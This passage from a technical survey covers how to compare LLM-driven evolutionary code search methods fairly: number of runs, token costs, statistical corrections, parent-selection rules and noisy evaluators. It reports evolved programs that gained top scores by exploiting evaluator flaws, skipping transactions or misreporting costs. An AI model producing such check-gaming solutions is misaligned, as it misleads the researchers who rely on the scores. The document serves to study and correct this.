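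Near-duplicate methods can also distort a ranking. Qwen3-Coder-Next has the worst average rank of the nine models in *Frontier-Eng*. It beat GPT-5.4 on 15 tasks, but beat Opus on only eight and tied with it on two. If an exact copy of Qwen were added to the table, GPT-5.4's average rank would worsen to 3.86 and Opus's to 3.82, which would put Opus first.

A developer who enters several versions of one model could unintentionally have the same effect. Benchmark designers can reduce the risk by allowing only one entry per model family or by ranking each new system against a fixed set of methods. They can also publish the full table of pairwise results, where GPT-5.4 would still beat Opus by 31 tasks to 16.

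## What makes a comparison between two methods fair

Win rates, average ranks and ratings are all based on whether one method's result was better than another's on the same task. The two scores share a unit, so they need no conversion. The comparison can still mislead if the methods ran too few times, if one used more resources or received more human help than the other, or if the evaluator accepted a solution that doesn't do the task.

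### Rankings from one run and from forty

*Evolution or Illusion?*, a September 2026 study, tests how much a ranking depends on the number of runs. It compares OpenEvolve with two more adaptive methods, AdaEvolve and EvoX. EvoX revises its own rules for choosing parents during a run. All three methods used GPT-5 mini and the same evaluators. Each method had forty runs of 200 iterations on each task, producing 8,000 programs per task.

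The recorded runs are enough to calculate the best score a user could expect from any smaller number of runs, $k$. Sort the forty final scores from worst to best. The $i$-th score is the best in a random group of $k$ if the other $k-1$ all come from the $i-1$ scores below it, so the expected best is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{40}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{40}{k}}\,x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th score. For $k=1$ this is the ordinary average, and for $k=40$ it is the single highest score.

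The table shows both ends of the range for two of the five tasks. One is Cloudcast, which involves planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres, and the other is a Heilbronn triangle problem. Higher scores are better in both.

| Method | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, forty runs | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 0.00119 (3rd) | 0.00182 (1st) | 0.02955 (2nd) | 0.03523 (1st) |
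| OpenEvolve | 0.00133 (2nd) | 0.00152 (3rd) | 0.02931 (3rd) | 0.03388 (3rd) |
| AdaEvolve | 0.00150 (1st) | 0.00159 (2nd) | 0.03039 (1st) | 0.03498 (2nd) |

On Cloudcast, EvoX moves from last place to first. But each forty-run figure is the score of one program, and EvoX's may be invalid. In their October study, Oved and colleagues found that the top EvoX program on Cloudcast misreported its costs. The two studies appear to share runs, since they use the same set-up and report the same unusual top score on another task. The Heilbronn evaluator had no such fault, but EvoX leads there by only 0.7 per cent at forty runs, which one lucky run could explain.

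The September study tested how soon a ranking settles by resampling the forty runs 2,000 times and comparing the ranking at smaller budgets with the ranking at the full budget. The two agreed steadily more often as runs were added, but adding iterations increased agreement only late in the runs. This test can't show that forty runs are enough, because at the full budget it compares the ranking with itself, so the disagreement must be zero.

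A rule that all methods must use the same number of runs can also favour one of them. On PRISM, a task about sharing servers between language models, EvoX did best when about 800 programs were split into 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22, so giving each method four long runs would favour EvoX. Letting each method use its own best split seems fairer, but the researchers found those splits only after generating 8,000 programs per method, and they don't yet know how to predict them. A developer who finds a good split by trial and error should include the trials when reporting how much compute the method used.

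### Thirty methods against one baseline

The more methods a study compares, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to luck. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search methods in a way that allows for this. They used three problems (circle packing, Heilbronn triangles and the second autocorrelation inequality) and four language models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, which makes 12 model–problem pairs. The study used more than 3.1 million model outputs in total.

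Their greedy baseline always has the model rewrite the best program found so far. The other methods add features one at a time, such as keeping several good programs or sometimes returning to a weak one, until they become OpenEvolve or the search part of another system, TTT-Discover. On each pair, every method had the same number of model outputs per run. The baseline had 100 runs on each pair with the two smaller models and 30 on each pair with the larger ones. Each of the other methods had five runs per pair.

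#### The majority-win statistic

Gupta and colleagues summarise each method in four steps:

1. For each of the 12 pairs, take the best of the method's five runs.
2. For each pair, draw five baseline runs at random and take their best.
3. Count the pairs on which the method's best is higher. Seven or more is a majority win.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 100,000 times and report the share of majority wins.

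The statistic turns a small, consistent advantage into a large number. A method with a 60 per cent chance of winning each pair wins a majority of the 12 pairs 67 per cent of the time, and a method with a 70 per cent chance does so 88 per cent of the time. A method no better than the baseline should average about 39 per cent rather than 50, because a six–six split doesn't count as a win. One of the paper's charts puts "no difference" at 50 per cent, so methods look slightly worse on it than they should.

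Resampling the baseline doesn't remove the luck in the method's own five runs, which stay the same in every trial. The researchers therefore add a permutation test. For each pair, they pool the method's five scores with the baseline's, draw five at random for an imaginary method, and calculate its majority-win statistic against the rest. If the real method is no different from the baseline, its five scores are like any other random draw. The test measures how often a random draw does at least as well as the method's actual scores.

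The best method builds on the top program 80 per cent of the time and on a random earlier one the other 20 per cent. It scored 0.914, which only 2.3 per cent of random deals matched. That would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if this were the only method tested, but among 30 useless methods, one or two would be expected to pass by luck.

Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest of the 30 percentages by 30, the next by 29, and so on. The best method's 2.3 per cent becomes 67.8 per cent, far above the threshold, and none of the 30 methods passes. The complete OpenEvolve had the lowest score, 0.033. This is about as unusually low as the best method's score is unusually high, so the test doesn't show that OpenEvolve is worse than the baseline either.

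This isn't evidence that all 30 methods are equally good. Five runs per pair can reveal only large differences, and correcting for 30 tests makes moderate ones even harder to detect. The 12 pairs also cover only three problems, so a method that suits Heilbronn triangles has an advantage on four of the pairs.

#### A result that looks more certain than it is

Gupta and colleagues also test each pair separately, but the probabilities they report can be far too low. One method returns to a random earlier program 30 per cent of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B on the Heilbronn problem, its five runs averaged 0.860, which isn't unusual for the baseline. Its best run scored 0.961, and none of the 30 baseline runs scored that high, so five runs drawn from them never reached it in 100,000 trials. The reported probability of such a result by chance is therefore below 0.00001.

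The trials could never have reached this method's highest score, because they only reuse the other method's 30 recorded scores. Even if the two methods were identical, the highest score of all 35 runs would be among this method's five one time in seven. The permutation test avoids this error by mixing all the scores before dividing them between the methods. The researchers call the separate results exploratory and base their main conclusion on the permutation test.

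### What each program costs

Two methods can generate the same number of programs but use different numbers of tokens. OpenEvolve puts other programs into the prompt alongside the parent, so it probably used more tokens than the greedy baseline in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, but it still did worse.

Oved and colleagues used the logs of 600 runs to measure how many tokens each new program takes. The average was 23,000 with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 33,900 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample took between 4,100 and 6,000, about a sixth as many. Its prompt contains only the task description, while an evolutionary prompt also includes the program to be edited and some earlier ones, which grow longer during the run. Retries and extra calls that steer the search use more tokens. At these rates, 27 million tokens are enough for 1,000 programs from EvoX or about 5,400 independent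 samples at 5,000 tokens each.

Many papers test whether evolution helps by comparing it with independent sampling at equal numbers of programs, but sampling then uses only about a sixth as many tokens. To correct this, Oved and colleagues replotted every run's best score against the tokens it had spent. At equal tokens, evolution's lead was 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task, and 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, which all used the Heilbronn task. On Cloudcast, OpenEvolve went from 2 per cent ahead of sampling at equal numbers of programs to 1 per cent behind at equal tokens, though the 1 per cent gap could be due to chance.

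Comparing the methods at equal cost instead of equal numbers of programs changed the results less than one might expect from the sixfold difference in cost. The average lead fell only from 9 to 7 per cent, and 11 of the 15 leads were already 5 per cent or less at equal numbers of programs. Extra samples added little because sampling had almost stopped improving. Its last doubling of programs raised the best score by 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast, the largest gain, and not at all on circle packing.

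Percentages of a raw score can't support Oved and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of evolution "largely vanishes". EvoX's 4 per cent lead on circle packing is about as large as the gap between a plain grid with one extra circle and the best known packing. Counting wins gives a very different impression. At equal tokens, evolution is ahead on 14 of the 15 pairs, although three of those leads are well under 1 per cent.

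Oved and colleagues point out that the comparison also favours sampling. They had 8,000 samples per task, so they stopped each comparison when the samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then, the evolutionary methods had used about a fifth of their recorded budget and were still improving. Their leads would probably have been larger in a longer comparison.

Counting tokens may also favour sampling. Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and many of the extra tokens that evolution uses are in long prompts. An evolved program therefore probably costs less than six times as much as a sample. Oved and colleagues report tokens because prices change, and readers can apply current prices if a paper lists input and output tokens separately.

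Changing the language model can affect the result more than changing the unit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17 to 26 per cent on Heilbronn and by 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 53 to 59 per cent on Cloudcast, where the two methods had been nearly level when both used GPT-5 mini. The result of a fair comparison with one model may therefore not hold with another.

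The number of tokens used to produce a program doesn't show whether the program improves the score enough to justify them. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, give every method the same token limit for each problem and count every model call towards it. Two methods that revise one program at a time, using feedback from public tests, scored about 200 points higher than OpenEvolve. Xu and colleagues explain that storing and showing earlier programs made OpenEvolve use more tokens for each new program, and that each program it tested also brought a smaller gain. Counting programs instead of tokens would have hidden only the first of these differences.

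### Who receives the help

Methods can also receive unequal help before the search begins. For example, ShinkaEvolve reached its best score in all three runs with the hints in its default circle-packing prompt, but in only one run without them. Comparing ShinkaEvolve with these hints to a rival without them could make its search method look better than it is.

Giving two methods the same hints doesn't make the comparison fully fair. ShinkaEvolve's hints made both simple methods worse, and Gideoni and colleagues suspect that its developers wrote them after watching where ShinkaEvolve went wrong. Suppose a hint prevents half of one method's errors but only 30 per cent of another's. The hint removes a larger share of the first method's errors, and it may distract the second from mistakes that matter more.

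Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave all methods a prompt with very little advice. This is a reasonable default, but it can disadvantage a method designed to make good use of advice. A starting program can also contain advice, so Gideoni and colleagues used an uninformative one where relevant.

Developers also help a method by adjusting its settings. Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve slightly because it wasn't competitive with the simple methods at its default settings. For example, they limited how many tokens the model could use for reasoning, which made each program cheaper. They didn't tune the simple methods much, so ShinkaEvolve had more help in this respect. But in the Kaggle competitions, the simple methods needed changes because their first programs almost never ran. The researchers added a step that sends a failed program back to the model for repair.

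Researchers can't remove every choice that affects a comparison, but they can make the same choices for every method. Gideoni and colleagues recommend using the same language models, domain knowledge and search space, which often means rerunning a rival method instead of copying its published score. They also ask anyone who announces a discovery to publish the prompt and the starting program. Where methods need different prompts, it is probably fairest to give each developer the same preparation time and to report that time with the result.

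### When the evaluator accepts an invalid solution

Counting wins only requires the evaluator to rank the solutions correctly. A score with an odd unit or a very nonlinear scale can still identify the correct winner. But if the evaluator gives an invalid solution the top score, the wrong method wins, and rescaling the scores can't fix that.

This happened in the transaction-scheduling task used in both the September and the October study. The task is to order database transactions, and the score rises as the total time to finish them falls. The evaluator didn't check that a schedule was complete, so a program could score well by leaving transactions out. The table shows each method's best program and its lead over independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

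| Method | Best score in forty runs | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 | Score relative to sampling, unchecked | The same, complete schedules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold lead falls to 2 per cent, and EvoX moves from last place to a narrow first. EvoX was the only method whose best program completed the whole task.

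More runs make this problem worse. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended with such a program. A researcher who picked three of the forty at random would include at least one of the two only 15 per cent of the time, but one who took the best of all forty would always include them. *Evolution or Illusion?* presents this as a benefit because many runs expose faults in the evaluator, but they do so only if somebody inspects the winning program.

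Rare faults can also distort an average. AdaEvolve's average score for a single run was 4,766, the highest of the three methods. If both invalid runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. The probability of improvement is much less sensitive, because two runs out of forty can change it by at most 0.05, however high their scores are.

#### Checking the winners

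To remove the invalid programs, Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and kept the best score that passed a completeness check. They needed to re-run a program only if its score beat the best valid score so far, which meant re-running about six programs per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to independent sampling. Checking only the surprising winner would have been unfair, because the other method's score might also have come from an invalid program.

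Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. On PRISM, the top-scoring program was invalid in 22 of the 120 runs, though a simple check caught these before they could affect the results. The circle-packing and Heilbronn evaluators check the finished arrangement, and the researchers found no invalid top-scoring programs on those tasks. Mathematical constructions are easier to check, because a few inequalities can settle whether a packing is valid.

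Removing invalid programs afterwards doesn't show what the search would have found with a sound evaluator. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all had the same fault, and over a third of all candidates received the faulty score. The method had used much of its budget on variations of an invalid idea. Oved and colleagues dropped three runs in which no valid program remained among the best. Researchers would have to correct the evaluator and run the search again to learn how good the methods are at the real task.

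#### Gains that disappear on private tests

A score can also be accurate for the tests that guide a search but misleading about performance on new ones. ALE-Bench uses public tests to guide the search and private tests for the final judgement. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 EvoTrace runs, covering ten ALE-Bench problems, and used the private tests to re-score the programs that had set new records on the public tests.

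Of the 30 runs, nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and twelve showed no change on the private tests. Six of the nine losses were 200 rating points or fewer, and some were only a few points, which may mean little. The other three were large. On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

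These figures don't show that ShinkaEvolve is more likely to overfit the public tests. On another problem, ahc027, ShinkaEvolve was the only one of four methods to improve on the private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted such losses better than the choice of method did. With so few runs per problem, ranking the methods by their private gains would be no more reliable than the single-run rankings for Cloudcast.

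When programs will run on new inputs, researchers should use only the public tests to guide the search, and count wins on the private tests. If a developer keeps trying versions of a method until its private score improves, the private tests are guiding the search too, and the result may reverse again on the next set of new inputs.

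## Choosing the best candidate during a search

A search method repeatedly chooses which earlier program to build on before it reports its final result. The scale of the scores can affect each choice, and so can luck if the evaluator is noisy.

### Selection by score and by rank

Proportional selection gives each program a chance of becoming the next parent equal to its score divided by the total of all scores. Suppose a search has found three programs whose circle packings score 2.630, 2.632 and 2.635. The total is 7.897, so their chances are 33.30, 33.33 and 33.37 per cent. The rule barely favours the best packing, although a lead of 0.003 matters this close to the record.

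Shifting every score by a constant changes these chances. If the evaluator reports only the amount above 2.62, the scores become 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015, and the best packing's chance rises to 41 per cent. If it reports the amount above 2.63, the best packing's chance is 71 per cent and the worst packing has no chance.

Another common rule makes the chance of choosing a candidate proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these chances, but changing the unit does. With $\tau = 0.005$, the best packing has a 52 per cent chance. If the unit were ten times smaller, every score would be ten times as large and that chance would rise to 99.7 per cent.

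*SePO* (2026), a method that evolves instructions for language models, sets the temperature to two thirds of the gap between the best and worst scores. This removes the effect of the unit unless the gap is so small that the method's minimum temperature of 0.05 applies. That minimum makes sense for scores based on accuracy, where 0.05 means five percentage points. It is far too high for the three packings and would make their chances of being chosen nearly equal again.

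Rank selection uses only the order of the scores. In a simple version, the worst of three programs gets one share of the selection probability, the next gets two and the best gets three.

| Rule | 2.630 | 2.632 | 2.635 | Changes to the scores that don't affect the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.4% | Multiplying by a positive constant |
| Exponential, fixed temperature of 0.005 | 19% | 29% | 52% | Adding a constant |
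| Exponential, temperature two thirds of the range | 14% | 25% | 61% | Both of these |
| Rank, with shares of 1, 2 and 3 | 17% | 33% | 50% | Any order-preserving rescaling |

Rank selection also keeps the pressure to improve steady. Watchmaker's documentation page *Rank Selection* explains that it reduces the effect of large differences early in the search and amplifies small ones later. *evortran* (2025), which describes another software package, adds that ranking helps stop a few very strong candidates from taking over too soon. *Escher-Loop* (2026) instead uses ranks because it evolves both programs that solve tasks and programs that improve other programs, and the sizes of their scores may not be comparable.

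### How three systems choose parents

ShinkaEvolve can use either the rank rule or the median-based rule from the first section. The median-based rule also multiplies each program's weight by $1/(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of offspring the program has had. One offspring halves a program's weight, so for packings with similar scores, the offspring count affects selection far more than the scores do. Raising $\lambda$, which sets how strongly scores matter, from 1 to 1,000 would give the best packing a 61 per cent chance of being chosen if none had offspring. But in the kissing problem, the same value would give equal weight to a configuration one sphere above the median and one 36 spheres above it.

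Scores also influence which language model ShinkaEvolve uses next. Lange and colleagues give a model a credit of $e^{g}-1$ when its program improves by $g$ on the better of the parent and the initial program. They intend this to reward bold changes, and they normalise the credits to remove the effect of each task's scale. But if the normalisation only divides the credits by a constant, some of that effect remains. Doubling a gain from 2 to 4 spheres multiplies the credit by about eight, while doubling a gain in total radius from 0.002 to 0.004 only about doubles it.

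OpenEvolve's rule for choosing a parent, as Gupta and colleagues write it, depends only on how the programs' scores rank. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it picks a parent at random from the best $K$ programs, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random from the whole history. With three packings in the history, $K = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the two better packings each have a 45 per cent chance of being picked and the worst has a 10 per cent chance. The prompt also includes programs from a grid that sorts them by features such as code length.

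TTT-Discover combines scores and ranks. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe this system, which keeps training its language model on the problem it is trying to solve. At each step it picks eight earlier solutions and makes 64 attempts to improve each one. It favours solutions with a high value of

$$Q+c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n}.$$

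Here $Q$ is the score of the best solution built directly from this one, or this solution's own score if the system hasn't built on it yet. $P$ is this solution's share by rank, as in the table's last row, and $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ is the range of stored scores. $n$ is the number of times the system has built on this solution or its descendants, and $T$ is the total number of times it has built on any solution. The constant $c$ is 1.

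For simplicity, suppose the system picks one packing at a time. It builds on the 2.635 packing first, and the only valid result scores 2.631. This lowers the 2.635 packing's $Q$ to 2.631, and the second term adds 0.0014, for a total of 2.6324. The unused 2.632 packing now has a total of 2.6341, so the system builds on that one next.

Adding a constant to all scores raises every total equally, and changing the unit multiplies every total by the same factor, so neither affects the choice. A nonlinear rescaling can affect it, because $Q$ depends on the gaps between scores. The system always keeps its starting solutions, so if one of them scored 0, the range would grow from 0.005 to 2.635. The second term would then be much larger than the gaps between the packings' scores, and almost every choice would depend on rank and past use.

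Scaling the bonus by the range is still better than using a fixed unit. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print for this rule omits the range, so with $c = 1$ the best of three unused solutions starts with a bonus of 0.5 on every task. This bonus equals half a sphere in the kissing problem, but a hundred times the range of the three packings' scores. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reuses the rule and keeps the range.

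Training the model raises the same problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a program whose record time is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but ordinary training would reward the two times almost equally. They instead weight each attempt by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and adjust $\beta$ until the weights are as uneven as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. Because $\beta$ adapts to the rewards, adding a constant to every reward or changing the unit doesn't affect the weights.

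### Google's advice on designing scores

Many tasks have several goals, and someone has to combine them into one score before the search can rank candidates. Suppose a program's score is its accuracy, between 0 and 1, minus its response time in milliseconds. Saving one millisecond then counts as much as raising accuracy from 0 to 1.

Google Cloud recommends that AlphaEvolve users rescale the measures to similar ranges before adding them. One way is to divide each measure by the starting program's value, so that all of them start at 1. If the starting program has an accuracy of 0.8 and takes 100 milliseconds, a gain of 0.008 in accuracy counts as much as a saving of 1 millisecond. If it takes 200 milliseconds, the same gain counts as much as a saving of 2 milliseconds. The starting program's values therefore determine how much a gain in accuracy counts relative to a saving in time, unless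 the user corrects this with weights.

Google Cloud's guidance also recommends amplifying very small differences by using a range such as 0 to 100, because a language model given scores of 0.0000001 and 0.00000001 in its prompt may not recognise that one candidate is much stronger. Rescaling wouldn't change which parent a rank rule chooses, but it could change how the model uses the programs in its prompt. Multiplying isn't enough for circle packing, because scores of 2.632 and 2.635 are still close together as percentages of the record, at 99.85 and 99.96. Setting the plain grid with its extra circle to 0 and the record to 100 separates them more, at 95.8 and 99.0.

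Scores can also be too coarse. If the score is the number of matches a game-playing program wins, many candidates tie, and the score doesn't distinguish narrow losses from heavy ones. The recommended solution is to add the share of points won, multiplied by a weight below 1, so that points break ties but never outweigh a win.

When no formula measures quality well, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of results and fitting a score to the expert's choices, much as Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

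### When the best score is a lucky one

Google's guidance is that evaluators should always give the same candidate the same score. That is difficult when the candidate calls a language model, because the model's answers vary. Using the same random choices each time would make the score repeatable, but it could still be high by luck.

Gideoni and colleagues studied this problem with scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. A scaffold is a program that makes up to ten calls to a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer each question. The search methods were ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds. Each search tried every scaffold three times on the 2024 questions, giving 90 evaluations per scaffold, and picked the most accurate one. The researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

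On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent for every search method, but by only about 5 per cent for majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. All the scaffolds found by search did worse than majority voting on these questions. The questions may have been harder, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell further for the searched scaffolds.

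This probably happened because the searches picked scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to 0.5 percentage points would take about 60 tries per question. With three tries, the standard deviation would be about $0.5\times\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2 points. Among 50 equally good scaffolds, the highest score would then be about 5 points too high on average.

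When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions also fell. Independent sampling had seemed the best search method, but its lead disappeared, and ShinkaEvolve's probability of improvement over it was 0.49.

### Screening first, then testing the finalists

Sixty tries per question would cost twenty times as much as three, and evaluating a scaffold already costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues therefore propose a staged evaluation:

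1. Test every candidate cheaply on a small set of evaluations.
2. Re-evaluate the top fifth with more repetitions.
3. For each of these finalists, estimate the probability of dominance, which is the chance that it beats all the others at once, and choose the highest.

With 50 scaffolds, the first stage takes 4,500 question evaluations at three tries per question, and the second takes 3,000 at ten tries per question. Giving all 50 scaffolds ten tries per question would take 15,000 evaluations, twice the two-stage total of 7,500.

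Screening can discard a good candidate by mistake, but much less often than choosing the winner immediately does. Suppose one scaffold is truly 3 points better than 49 equal rivals and each score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. After the first stage, that scaffold would have the highest score only about one time in five, but it would be in the top ten about seven times in ten. The second stage should use fresh evaluations, because reusing the first scores would favour candidates that were lucky in the first stage.

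The same approach can save money when scores aren't noisy. OpenEvolve can run cheap tests first to filter out bad programs, and Google Cloud recommends fully evaluating only promising candidates when evaluation is expensive.

#### The probability of dominance

To calculate this probability for a candidate $A_1$, take one result from each of the $M$ candidates and check whether $A_1$ has the best one. Repeat this for every possible combination of results and average the credit. If each candidate has $N$ results, the formula is

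$$P(A_1\text{ dominates})=\frac{1}{N^M}\sum_{i_1=1}^{N}\cdots\sum_{i_M=1}^{N}S(i_1,\ldots,i_M),$$

where $i_m$ is the number of the result taken from candidate $m$. The credit $S$ is 1 if $A_1$ alone is best, $1/k$ if it is one of $k$ candidates that tie for best, and 0 otherwise. Counting $A_1$ itself in $k$ corrects the printed formula's treatment of ties.

Suppose three scaffolds each answer the 30 questions twice. A gets 12 and 15 right, B gets 12 and 13, and C gets 11 and 14. There are eight ways to take one score from each scaffold.

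| A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 11 | A and B tie |
| 12 | 12 | 14 | C |
| 12 | 13 | 11 | B |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | C |
| 15 | 12 or 13 | 11 or 14 | A, in all four combinations |

The probability of dominance is 4.5/8 (0.56) for A, 1.5/8 (0.19) for B and 2/8 (0.25) for C. B and C have the same average, and each beats the other half the time. C has a higher probability of dominance than B because its results vary more, and its 14 can beat A's weaker result while B's 12 can't.

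This preference for variable results grows with the number of finalists. Suppose one scaffold always gets 12 right, while each of nine others gets 11 two times in three and 13 one time in three. The steady scaffold has the highest average and beats any single rival two times in three. But it beats all nine with probability $(2/3)^9$, or 0.026, while each rival's probability of dominance is 0.108. Someone who needs a reliable scaffold should therefore also check the average and the pairwise results.

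With the staged evaluation and the probability of dominance, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than any found without them. That scaffold performed about as well as majority voting with ten answers, which needs no search. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra evaluations and how much from selecting by the probability of dominance.

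### What rank-based choice gives up

Rank selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it treats a breakthrough the same as a gain the size of a rounding error. The rule with shares of 1, 2 and 3 gives the best program a 50 per cent chance of becoming the parent whether the scores are 2.630, 2.632 and 2.635, or 2.630, 2.632 and 2.632000001. In the second case, the two leading programs may have found the same packing, yet one is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the other. The chances are also the same for scores of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.635, so the search would still choose one of the two much weaker packings half the time.

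Treating tiny gaps as ties solves the first problem. The two nearly identical packings would then each have a 42 per cent chance. *SePO* similarly allows for noise by keeping a new candidate that scores slightly below its parent, but neither rule gives extra credit for a breakthrough.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve the size of gains when it scores its own search rules. It multiplies the gain over a period by $\log(1+s)$, where $s$ is the best score at the start of that period, and divides by the square root of the number of programs tried. The logarithm is meant to give more credit for gains near the frontier, where progress is harder, but it has almost no effect in circle packing. The step from 2.541 to 2.632 is 23.3 times as large as the step from 2.632 to 2.6359, and it still counts 22.9 times as much after the logarithmic weighting.

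A large gain isn't a reliable sign of a new idea either. In circle packing, Gupta and colleagues found that many runs with GPT-OSS-20B stalled near a rescaled score of 0.9645. The runs got past this score after combining an exact method for choosing the radii with a better search for the centres. Near 0.98, further gains often came from optimising centres and radii together. Each of these changes of method raised the score by a few hundredths at most. OpenEvolve's grid can help preserve such changes because it can keep a program with unusual features even when others score higher. But a feature such as code length may not distinguish a new method from a longer version of an old one.
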